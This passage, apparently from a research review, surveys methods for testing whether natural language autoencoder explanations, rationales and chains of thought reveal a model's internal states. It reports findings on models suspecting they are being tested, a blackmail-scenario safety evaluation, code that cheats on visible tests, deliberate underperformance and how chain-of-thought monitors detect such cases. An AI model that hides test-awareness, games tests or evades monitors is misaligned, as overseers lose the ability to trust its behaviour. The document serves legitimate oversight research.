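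Explanations did much better when the false accounts came from other conversations. The judge then scored 0.857 for Qwen, so the explanations usually showed which conversation they described. They failed on details, such as whether the user asked about a trademark or a copyright.

Two features of the test favor the transcript. Denamganaï kept a rival only if a model that read the transcript had already rejected it, which makes a near-perfect transcript score more likely. The explanation also came from a single activation, and an auditor would normally read several. But other tools that read the same activation did no better than the NLA. The logit lens gave a gain of at most 7%. An activation oracle for Gemma gave 19%, although it was instructed only to describe the text, which isn't the task it was best prepared for.

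Private codes between verbalizer and reconstructor don't explain the weak results either. Denamganaï embedded the accounts and explanations with the NLA's own reconstructor, and then with the reconstructor from the other model's NLA. For Qwen's explanations, the other model's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own at separating true from false accounts. For Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did better on the original wording, but it too failed on paraphrases.

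### Hidden attributes and the choice of reader

In Denamganaï's lineups, the judge could extract nearly everything from the transcript. A weaker reader can do better with explanations than with the text they came from. Bazzani and Mossing chose three attributes that help predict the next word but that a chatbot rarely has to state: the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away.

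The researchers then had Qwen3-8B name each attribute, either from the document or from NLA explanations of its own activations at four to eight points in the document. They phrased the request 32 ways, in case a bad prompt was lowering accuracy. With almost every phrasing, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations than with the document.

Claude Opus 4.8, given only the documents, was much more accurate than Qwen was with the explanations. The documents therefore contained clues to these attributes that a more capable model could use. The explanations contained usable information for Qwen, but they may add little or nothing for an auditor who can run Opus on the document.

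Bazzani and Mossing's experiment can't settle that, because the explanations replaced the document instead of supplementing it. The explanations could still help with a few essays that Opus gets wrong, even though their overall accuracy is lower.

The result also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Opus can infer from an essay that its author probably grew up speaking Japanese, but this doesn't show whether Qwen has inferred it too. If the explanations reflect Qwen's activations, they are evidence about Qwen that reading the essay can't provide. The evidence is imperfect because the verbalizer is a version of Qwen3-8B and might have made the inference on its own. Comparing its answers with the author's true native language can't show whether the inference was already in Qwen's activations or the verbalizer made it.

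### Assumptions and suspicions that the text doesn't state

Auditors mostly want to use NLAs to find beliefs that the target model doesn't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' clearest case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian long before the model replied in that language, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from replying in Russian.

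The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside responses left in the original language, and they later found such data. Across five conversations with five different languages, the explanations named the language of the coming reply far more often than any other foreign language. Someone who read only the English text before the reply would have little reason to expect a reply in Russian. The training data also provided a check that didn't depend on the NLA.

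Independent checks are harder to find for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer intends to replace it and is having an affair. It doesn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentions a test, but an NLA explanation contains the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

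To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues collected explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript's responses. They counted the transcript as aware if a language model flagged at least one of the 50. The model's verdicts agreed with those of two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. They then made three comparisons:

- On 16 evaluations, the share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% in 10. In 7 of those 10, the model never voiced a suspicion. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, or 4%, and both were about designing evaluations.
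- The researchers computed a vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector to the activations raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

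Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the percentages, so they have no direct meaning, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare conditions. The method also missed cases on the blackmail test, where it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the passage where the model expressed suspicion.

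Šekrst and Geld accept that these comparisons detect some internal state, but they argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. It could represent the artificial style of the prompt or the format of a benchmark, and the comparisons would give the same results. The objection is strongest for the comparisons that change the text, because a language model that read only the transcripts would probably also flag evaluations more often than coding sessions, and rewritten prompts less often than the originals. Some of the explanations counted as showing awareness only identify the format of a well-known programming benchmark.

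Adding or subtracting the vector is a better test because the prompts stay the same. It shows that the verbalizer responds to something in the activations beyond the prompt. The drop after subtraction suggests that the unaltered activations contained some of that signal. But the vector came from prompts that differ in whether they mention testing, so it may represent the topic of testing more than the suspicion of being tested.

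An auditor could instead ask the model whether the conversation looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA. First, a follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it hadn't drawn while responding, whereas the verbalizer receives only one activation. Second, a deceptive model might deny that it suspected a test. They present the first reason as speculation and acknowledge elsewhere that a verbalizer could draw inferences of its own. They also note that a linear probe might avoid both problems.

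### Same text, different weights or activations

Holding the text constant rules out a verbalizer merely restating it. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this with taboo models, which hint at a secret word but never say it. They used three copies of each of four base models, with the secrets "moon", "ship" and "snow", and left the public NLAs for the base models unchanged.

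The three copies of a base model, each with its own secret word, received identical prompts that contained none of the secret words. The explanations named the copy's own secret at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's secret at no more than 2.8%. A general tendency of the verbalizer to produce a word like "moon" can't account for this difference, because it would affect the explanations of all three copies equally. So the explanations added information about the weights that a reader couldn't have got from the prompts.

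Even so, at least three quarters of the explanations didn't name the secret. The researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to notice it among all the other words, many of them invented.

Karvonen and colleagues had already given activation oracles the difference between two models' activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this with NLAs and taboo models:

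Δ = h(taboo model) − h(base model)

Explanations of Δ contained the secret for most of the taboo models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text is the same in every conversation, so the auditor doesn't need a well-chosen prompt.

NLAs train only on whole activations, so it isn't obvious that they can describe a difference between two. To check, Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations for single words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman". At the word's own position, 80% to 87% of the explanations named the expected answer, here "queen", and almost none named the subtracted word. In some analogies, explanations of a single added word never mentioned the answer, but explanations of the combined vector still named it 77% to 82% of the time, so the verbalizer wasn't just listing associations with that word.

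Researchers can also keep the weights and the text fixed and alter the activation. Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 while it processed unrelated web pages, then checked whether the explanations mentioned the concept. The standard NLA mentioned it more reliably when reading layer 12 or 18 than when reading layer 24, the layer it was trained on. On six taboo models, it also found the secret more often from an earlier layer. So when an explanation omits a concept, the reason may only be that the verbalizer read the wrong layer. An NLA that received activations from 28 layers did better on both tests.

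These tests show that explanations can add information about weights and altered activations. But as with activation oracles, success with planted signals is weak evidence that an NLA could detect a passing suspicion in an ordinary model.

Editing an explanation provides evidence about causes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The explanation of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". A reader could guess this from the carrot and the rhyme, so the word adds little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation.

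The steering worked about half the time, with lines ending in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". This is evidence that the NLA had found something that affects the rhyme, although adding a vector for "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" regardless of any plan.

### What a hint says and what it causes

Three tests with hints show how much the results depend on the wording of the question. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' five tests, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks one option. The square marks either the correct option every time or a wrong one every time, and the explanation should reveal which. Anyone who can answer the questions can work this out from the text.

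Bazzani and Mossing instead tested whether an explanation reveals why a model gave a wrong answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. Sometimes the model chose the wrong option because of the mark, and sometimes it would have chosen it anyway. The researchers distinguished these cases by removing the mark and running the model again. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge then had to tell the two kinds apart using an explanation of the activation at the last mark.

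Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and the changes that helped on most other tests didn't help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

Denamganaï's results suggest that, at least in a similar setting, the NLA leaves out some information that is present. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B answered multiple-choice questions with hints such as a professor's opinion. In half the cases the hint changed the answer, and in the other half the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The judge had to decide whether the hint had caused the answer, and the transcripts look alike in both cases.

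A judge who knows the right answers can do well on this test without any information about the model. Hints that changed the answer always pointed to wrong options, while the others usually pointed to correct ones, so the judge can score 0.82 on Qwen's general-knowledge questions by blaming the hint whenever it is wrong. The shuffled-evidence floor doesn't account for this shortcut, because shuffling also removes the question. Denamganaï therefore also scored only the cases where the hint pointed to a wrong option, on which the shortcut does no better than chance.

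In those cases, a language model that read Qwen's explanations gained nothing, and no method of reading either NLA's explanations gained more than 8%. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question and the fact that an answer was about to follow. The explanations therefore failed on both levels, because they omitted even the kind of hint, which is plainly visible in the prompt.

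A linear probe on the same activations did better. On the general-knowledge questions, it distinguished the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. For Qwen, the probe reached 0.84 on questions where the model's own answer was wrong with or without the hint, so knowing the correct answers didn't help. An auditor relying on the NLA would have missed a signal that the much simpler probe found, though the probe needed labeled examples and the NLA didn't.

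The text may also contain part of the probe's signal. A judge that read Qwen's transcripts up to the answer gained 17% on the cases with wrong hints, perhaps by estimating how tempting each hint was. On Gemma's transcripts, it gained only 4%. A classifier trained on the same prompts would show how much of the probe's advantage remains after accounting for the wording of the question and the hint.

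## Measuring what a written rationale or chain of thought adds

The weights and the input determine every activation that a probe or verbalizer reads, but they don't determine a chain of thought, because the target model samples it. A chain of thought can also influence the answer, whereas a rationale written after the answer cannot. The model generates that rationale with the answer already in its context, so it can produce an argument for whatever answer it gave.

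A rationale or chain of thought can predict the answer without explaining it. The question may be so easy that anyone could guess the model's answer, or the text may reveal the answer outright, which researchers call label leakage. "The answer is B" allows a perfect prediction but gives no reason for choosing B. To measure what the reasoning adds, a researcher has to subtract what the question and the stated answer contribute to the prediction.

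### Sorting rationales by whether they leak

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a small language model, T5-Base, to predict a target model's answers. During training they sometimes hid the question or the rationale, so that the predictor learned to work with either one alone. It then made three predictions for each test example, using the question and rationale together, the question alone, and the rationale alone.

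The third prediction sorts the examples. If the predictor gets the answer right from the rationale alone, the rationale counts as leaking. Within each group, the researchers subtract the accuracy without the rationale from the accuracy with it, and leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the plain average of the two results:

LAS = ½ (gain among leaking rationales + gain among non-leaking rationales)

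In a made-up example, 80 of 100 rationales leak. The rationales raise the number of correct predictions from 60 to 80 in the leaking group, a gain of 0.25, and from 12 to 14 in the other group, a gain of 0.10. LAS is the average of these two gains, 0.175, while the gain over all 100 examples is 0.22. The leaking group gets half the weight in LAS, however many rationales it contains.

Hase and colleagues tested rationales on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The table shows the predictor's accuracy when given both the question and the rationale, and LAS in percentage points. In the first row, the predictor predicts the answers of the people who wrote the rationales.

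| Source of the rationale | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS | SNLI: accuracy | SNLI: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 | 98.4 | 4.3 |
| Model, one rationale per option, then a choice | 88.5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 6.7 |
| Model, written to fit its answer | 92.3 | −1.3 | 99.97 | 4.3 |
| Model, written without seeing its answer | 81.1 | −7.1 | 93.7 | −15.8 |

On CommonsenseQA, the rationales written to fit the answer gave the highest accuracy, but their LAS was indistinguishable from zero. Ranking by accuracy alone would have placed them above the human-written rationales.

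LAS weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally, so a few examples can have a great deal of influence. Measured with the predictor, about 85% of human-written rationales leaked on CommonsenseQA and 97% on SNLI. Each non-leaking rationale on SNLI therefore counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. If every rationale leaks, LAS is undefined because the non-leaking group is empty.

The sorting is also imprecise. With three possible labels, as on SNLI, a predictor that guesses blindly will classify a third of uninformative rationales as leaking. Three of the researchers made the predictions for 600 examples and could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 rationales that T5 had classified as not leaking. The correlation between their gains from individual rationales and T5's was only 0.29.

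Asking people to rate the rationales doesn't solve the problem. Crowdworkers' ratings barely correlated with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the answer could be inferred from the rationale alone.

### Comparing with a rationale that adds nothing

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) constructs a vacuous rationale, which combines the question and answer in one sentence without giving a reason, and uses it as the baseline. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator.

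REV is the conditional V-information that a rationale r adds to the vacuous one, b. For an answer y,

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

Here g and g′ are two copies of a larger T5 model, one trained with both rationales and the other with only the vacuous one. Both learn from correct answers and human-written rationales. A score above zero means the rationale contains support for the answer that the vacuous one lacks.

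Chen and colleagues applied REV to four benchmarks. ECQA and CoS-E contain different human rationales for CommonsenseQA. QuaRTz asks about relationships such as whether more of one thing causes less of another, and e-SNLI adds rationales to SNLI. The models in the last three columns are fine-tuned versions of T5.

| Benchmark | People | Model given the correct answer | Model, answer first | Model, rationale first |
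|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The low human score on CoS-E fits that dataset's reputation for poor rationales. Most e-SNLI rationales follow a template such as "A implies B", which is almost the same as the vacuous rationale.

Crowdworkers rated the amount of new information in 230 ECQA examples, and their ratings ranked the four sources in the same order as REV. LAS reversed the last two. For 80% of 250 rationales written by GPT-3, the sign of the REV score agreed with people's judgment of whether the rationale supported the answer.

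Chen and colleagues also scored chains of thought on commonsense questions. GPT-3's chains averaged 0.92 and those of Google's LaMDA averaged 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. For both models, chains scored about as high when they led to wrong answers as when they led to right ones, and they supported the model's answer either way. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation, but an auditor may want it, since a chain that reveals a mistaken belief helps her predict a mistaken answer.

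A more serious problem is that the baseline, a vacuous sentence, states the answer. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the evaluator can read the answer from that sentence, almost no uncertainty remains for any rationale to remove. A positive REV score therefore depends on the evaluator being unable to extract the answer from the baseline.

### Making the evaluator ignore the leak

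RORA takes the question alone as the baseline and tries to remove the leak from the rationale instead. Write R for the rationale and R_L for the part that leaks. The quantity to estimate is the conditional V-information of the rest:

score = I_V(R without R_L → Y | X)

Simply deleting the leaking words doesn't work well in free text, so Jiang and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Train a very simple classifier to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and find the words it relies on most. A simple classifier is likely to pick up the leak and miss the reasoning.
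2. Have a language model rewrite those words once for each possible answer. "The answer is true" gets a twin that claims the answer is false, while most of the reasoning stays the same.
3. Train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty for depending on anything that changes between them.
4. Compare its log probability for the correct answer with that of a model that sees only the question.

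They tested the metric on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. The human rationales list those facts. A good metric should score these rationales about the same with or without the answer appended, and well above rationales with no facts.

| Metric | Facts | Facts plus answer | Question and answer joined | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA without its correction | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
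| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The scores in the first row appear to be in natural-logarithm units, in which one bit is 0.69. Without the correction, a bare answer therefore scores nearly the maximum possible on an evenly balanced true-or-false question. REV also ranks the bare answer first on this dataset. But on ECQA, REV scored human rationales at 0.284 and bare answers at −0.010, so its vulnerability to bare answers depends on the task.

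REV's agreement with human ratings didn't hold on StrategyQA either. Across individual rationales written by four language models, REV's correlation with human ratings was 0.05, and RORA's was 0.36. Chen and colleagues' test ranked four sources of rationales, which is easier than ranking individual ones. Even RORA's correlation is too low for judging a single rationale reliably.

RORA's scores also depend on its settings. If the penalty is too weak, the evaluator still uses the leak, but if it is too strong, the evaluator ignores the reasoning too and every score falls toward zero. Researchers can check for this by appending the answer to some good rationales and adjusting the settings, on separate data, until adding the answer no longer changes the scores.

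### One question through all three metrics

Suppose a target model answers "no" to the question "Can a grown giraffe stand upright in a room with a 3-meter ceiling?" A small predictor that sees only the question gives "no" a probability of 40%. A researcher then scores three possible rationales:

- Restating: "A grown giraffe can't stand upright in a room with a 3-meter ceiling."
- Leaking: "The answer is no."
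- Informative: "Grown giraffes are more than 4 meters tall."

All the numbers in this example are invented. The gains are in bits, except for LAS, which counts correct predictions.

| Rationale | Gain without correction | LAS for this example | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating | log₂(0.98/0.40) = 1.29 | 1, leaking group | log₂(0.80/0.80) = 0 | log₂(0.42/0.40) = 0.07 |
| Leaking | log₂(0.98/0.40) = 1.29 | 1, leaking group | log₂(0.95/0.80) = 0.25 | log₂(0.40/0.40) = 0 |
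| Informative | log₂(0.80/0.40) = 1.00 | 1, non-leaking group | log₂(0.90/0.80) = 0.17 | log₂(0.80/0.40) = 1.00 |

Every rationale corrects a wrong prediction, so each gets an LAS of 1. LAS can distinguish them only through its group averages over a whole dataset. REV gives the restating rationale a score of zero because it uses that sentence as its baseline. But its evaluator predicts the answer from that sentence with only 80% confidence, so "The answer is no" still scores higher than the giraffe's height. RORA's evaluator is trained to ignore words that state the answer, so only the height is useful to it.

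The 1.00-bit gain depends on the predictor not knowing how tall giraffes are. A capable reader might already give "no" a probability of 99%, in which case a rationale can add at most 0.014 bits. That reader would learn much more if the target model had answered "yes" and explained that giraffes are about 2 meters tall. If this rationale raised the reader's probability of "yes" from 1% to 90%, it would add 6.5 bits of information about the model's answer, even though its claim about giraffes is false.

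To measure what a rationale adds about the target model's answers, the researcher must train and score the predictor on those answers, as Hase and colleagues did. If the labels are the correct answers instead, the metrics measure how well the rationale supports the correct answer.

### What a chain must contain to help a monitor

Leakage can be useful to a monitor, which reads a model's reasoning or actions and flags suspected misbehavior. If a chain states that the model will write code that passes only the visible tests, the monitor can act on that without knowing why. A researcher still has to subtract what the prompt reveals, because under the limit Anwar and colleagues derived, a chain can help only by providing information that the prompt doesn't.

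They also ask whether it is enough for the chain to be informative about the output in general. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain, O the output and Y a property of the output, such as whether the code cheats. Then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The left side is all the information the chain adds about the output. The first term on the right is the part about cheating, and the second is the rest. A chain that discusses variable names in detail may reveal a lot about the code but nothing about whether it cheats. Adding information about the output is therefore necessary for the chain to help a monitor, but not sufficient.

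A real monitor can fall short of the ideal one in two ways. It may mispredict what the model will output after a given chain, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. Or it may fail to recognize cheating even when it is given the output, which they call elicitation error. A researcher can check for elicitation error by showing the monitor the finished code. If the monitor still misclassifies the code, a more informative chain may not help.

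The total on the left side can be estimated without labels for cheating. Sample several chains for one prompt, and compare the probability of an output o after its own chain z with its average probability after all the sampled chains z′:

estimate = log₂ p(o | z, x) − log₂ [average of p(o | z′, x)]

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and an average of 0.2 across the chains sampled for the prompt, its chain contributes 2 bits. Anwar and colleagues used 16 chains per prompt, which caps the estimate at 4 bits before adjusting for the output's length, though the true value can be higher.

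Because this estimate rewards any chain that makes the output predictable, a model trained to increase it could copy its answer into the chain. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) checks for this by deleting copies of the answer before scoring the chains. On one set of science questions, the trained model scored 3.65 out of 4 with the copies and 3.66 without. On coding problems, a monitor caught 1.4% of cases before training. After training, it caught 37.4% with the copies and 35.6% without, a difference well within the margin of error. Copied answers therefore account for little of the improvement.

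### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

A monitor often sees what the model did as well as what it wrote beforehand. In Anwar and colleagues' setup, the prompt and the output together determine the property, apart from chance that has nothing to do with the chain. For an ideal monitor that already has the output, this leaves

I(Y; Z | X, O) = 0

The chain can then help only a limited monitor, such as one that would miss the cheating in 2,000 lines of code but recognize it from a sentence describing it. But the chain could help even an ideal monitor predict facts about the model's processing, such as whether a hint caused an answer.

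OpenAI's evaluations cover both kinds of property. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which runs them on two Google models, describes three types. Intervention evaluations change the prompt and test whether the reasoning reveals the effect. Process evaluations use problems with a known set of solution paths and try to determine which one the model took. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the reasoning shows the model using a known property of its output.

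Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, score monitors with a metric called g-mean². The g-mean, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) defines it, is the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, so its square is their product:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases it doesn't flag. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

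In intervention evaluations, a model may choose the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint, so Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If the model chooses the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% without, the hint's total effect is 40 percentage points, or about two thirds of the hinted answers in runs with the hint. The metric takes this share into account because a monitor can't be expected to find the hint's influence in runs where it had none.

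Small measured effects can be noise. If a hint does nothing, chance will still make its effect look positive on about half of the problems, and the monitor will appear to miss influences that never existed. To reduce this problem, Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect and the remaining 40% to compute the score. In one evaluation of deliberate underperformance, the score had seemed to drop late in training. With the filter, too few problems showed a clear effect from about step 600 onward to report a score.

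To measure what the reasoning added, the researcher should score one monitor that sees only the actions and another that sees the actions and the reasoning, then subtract the first score from the second. One monitor's g-mean² doesn't show this. Subtracting the action-only score from that of a monitor that sees only the reasoning can hide a gain, for the same reason that separate probe scores can.

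*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports results for all three kinds of monitor on models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only actions did much worse overall than the other two, but the room for improvement varied widely. On one judgment task, the action-only monitor scored 95.6% for the larger model with four passes, leaving at most 4.4 points for the reasoning to add. For the smaller model, the action-only score was 93.5% with four passes and 31.8% with eight.

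Comparisons between models also need to account for chain length. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* notes that longer chains are generally easier to monitor, and that DiffusionGemma writes shorter ones than the ordinary Gemma model. Guan and colleagues therefore plot scores against length. Length also matters for interpreting recent declines in monitorability. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than for earlier models. A lower score could mean that the chains contain less of the relevant information, or that the information is in a form the monitor can't use.

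### Whether added information shows faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it represents the computation that produced the answer. For hard problems, there is a good argument that a chain that helps predict the answer partly meets this standard. Within a single pass through the network, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a long series of dependent steps must therefore go through the written chain, which serves as the model's working memory. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out its steps, the text must contain some of the intermediate results that the answer depends on.

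The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a chain can be informative about the output without affecting it. Anwar and colleagues note that a chain can also be informative because it is an after-the-fact explanation or because it contains part of the output. Suppose a model will answer B whatever it writes in its chain, and the chain argues for B. A reader who couldn't predict the answer from the prompt still gains information from the chain.

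Hase and colleagues' results include a case of this kind. In two of their designs, one model both gave the answer and wrote a rationale that had no influence on it. The rationales were more useful for predicting the answer when the model wrote them to fit that answer than when it wrote them without seeing it. LAS was 6 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 20 points higher on SNLI.

Guan and colleagues also argue that a monitor doesn't need complete faithfulness. A model may skip 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, and a monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the rest. They therefore measure monitorability and care about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability. Their approach is reasonable for catching misbehavior, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know why the model gave an answer.

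The chain's information about the answer is weak evidence of faithfulness if the model can do the task equally well without the chain. A researcher can test this by making the model answer immediately. If its accuracy stays the same, the argument from working memory doesn't apply. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models which predict text better before further training also reason better without a chain, so this result may become more common.

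If accuracy collapses, the model probably needed something in the chain, but some of the stated reasons may still be false, and others may be missing. For example, a model might need to write out its arithmetic to narrow five options to two, then choose B because of a hint it never mentions. The arithmetic would be faithful and would add information about the answer, but a reader would still be wrong about why the model chose B. Finding that error requires predicting what the model would do if the prompt were different.

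## Testing whether an explanation improves predictions of the model's behavior

Prediction tests work for every kind of explanation, whereas control tasks suit probes and leakage adjustment suits rationales. A researcher changes the target model's input and asks a predictor, usually another language model, to forecast what the target model will do, once with the explanation and once without it. An explanation that gives the real reason for an answer should improve the forecast, because the reason determines which changes to the input matter. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for such forecasts counterfactual simulatability.

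### One forecast with the explanation and one without

Suppose a model concludes that a patient has no heart disease and explains that the patient's age made the difference. The explanation implies that the answer could change for an older patient with the same symptoms. The test has four steps:

1. Run the target model on an input, and record its answer and the explanation.
2. Change the input, run the model again and record the new answer.
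3. Give the predictor the original input, the original answer and the changed input, and ask it to forecast the new answer.
4. Ask for another forecast with the explanation added, and compare the accuracy of the two forecasts over many cases.

The predictor needs the original answer in step 3, because otherwise the explanation gets credit for what the answer already reveals. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also tested a baseline without that answer in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Alibaba's Qwen 3 0.6B had the largest gain in its family with this baseline but the smallest in the standard test. The model picks the same option for almost every question, so a single answer reveals most of its behavior.

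A large change to the question can make the model's answer depend on information that the explanation doesn't contain. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. If the changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the explanation isn't enough to predict the answer, because it doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. Mayne and colleagues therefore used small changes. Most of their questions came from datasets that describe people by a fixed list of features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. The changed input was usually another entry that differed in one or two features.

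### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible, as Denamganaï did in the lineup test:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, each with two possible answers, and averaged the accuracy of five predictors. For Qwen 3 0.6B, the model's explanations raised average accuracy from 65.73% to 69.51%. The normalized gain is the 3.78-point increase divided by the largest possible increase, 3.78/34.27 = 11.03%, which is a net reduction of about one in nine of the predictors' errors.

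This was the lowest figure among the 18 models, and the highest was 36.51%, for Google's Gemma 3 4B. Normalizing can change how two models rank. Explanations by Qwen 3 4B raised predictors' accuracy by 7.44 percentage points and those by Claude Opus 4.5 raised it by 7.38, but predictors started from a higher baseline for Opus, so its normalized gain was 28.4%, compared with 24.2% for Qwen.

No predictor can be perfect if the target model answers inconsistently, so Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers to each question to estimate the highest achievable normalized gain for two models. A predictor that always predicted the most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains from the models' explanations were nearly equal, at 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but Qwen's was 46% of its achievable gain and Gemma's was 38%.

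The normalized gain still depends on which model makes the predictions. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%. On a smaller set of cases, they raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%. Part of the difference may arise because explanations correct a tendency to predict changes too often. When the target model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of cases without an explanation and in 20.4% with one. Gemini made this mistake less often without explanations. A researcher could check how much of the gain comes from this correction by telling the baseline predictor how often the target model's answers change.

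Averages also hide explanations that mislead. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoids taking action. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the target model, all five predictors were wrong even with the explanation. On the moral dilemmas, the normalized gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%, meaning predictors did better without its explanations.

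### How much another model's explanation helps

An explanation could produce a positive gain without drawing on anything inside the target model, because any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help the predictor. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows normalized gains for the three strongest models in each family.

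| Target model's family | Own explanation | Other family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so another capable model given the same question can supply most of what a model's own explanation adds. The remaining difference was statistically significant for every family. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's focused on low salary, junior position, age and education. The changed question gave the employee more education and a longer tenure, and the two models answered it differently. All five predictors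 were right when given the target model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The control supports the weaker conclusion that a model's explanation contains information specific to that model. The other models were explaining their own answers and had no access to the target model's past behavior. An outsider who had read a thousand of GPT-5.2's earlier predictions might also have learned that it weights tenure heavily.

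Model-specific information played a larger role in a similar comparison. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5 mini predict how three small models would answer a second question about a passage. Llama 3 8B's chain of thought on the first question raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. About three quarters of Llama's gain therefore came from information about the passage that helped predict any of the models.

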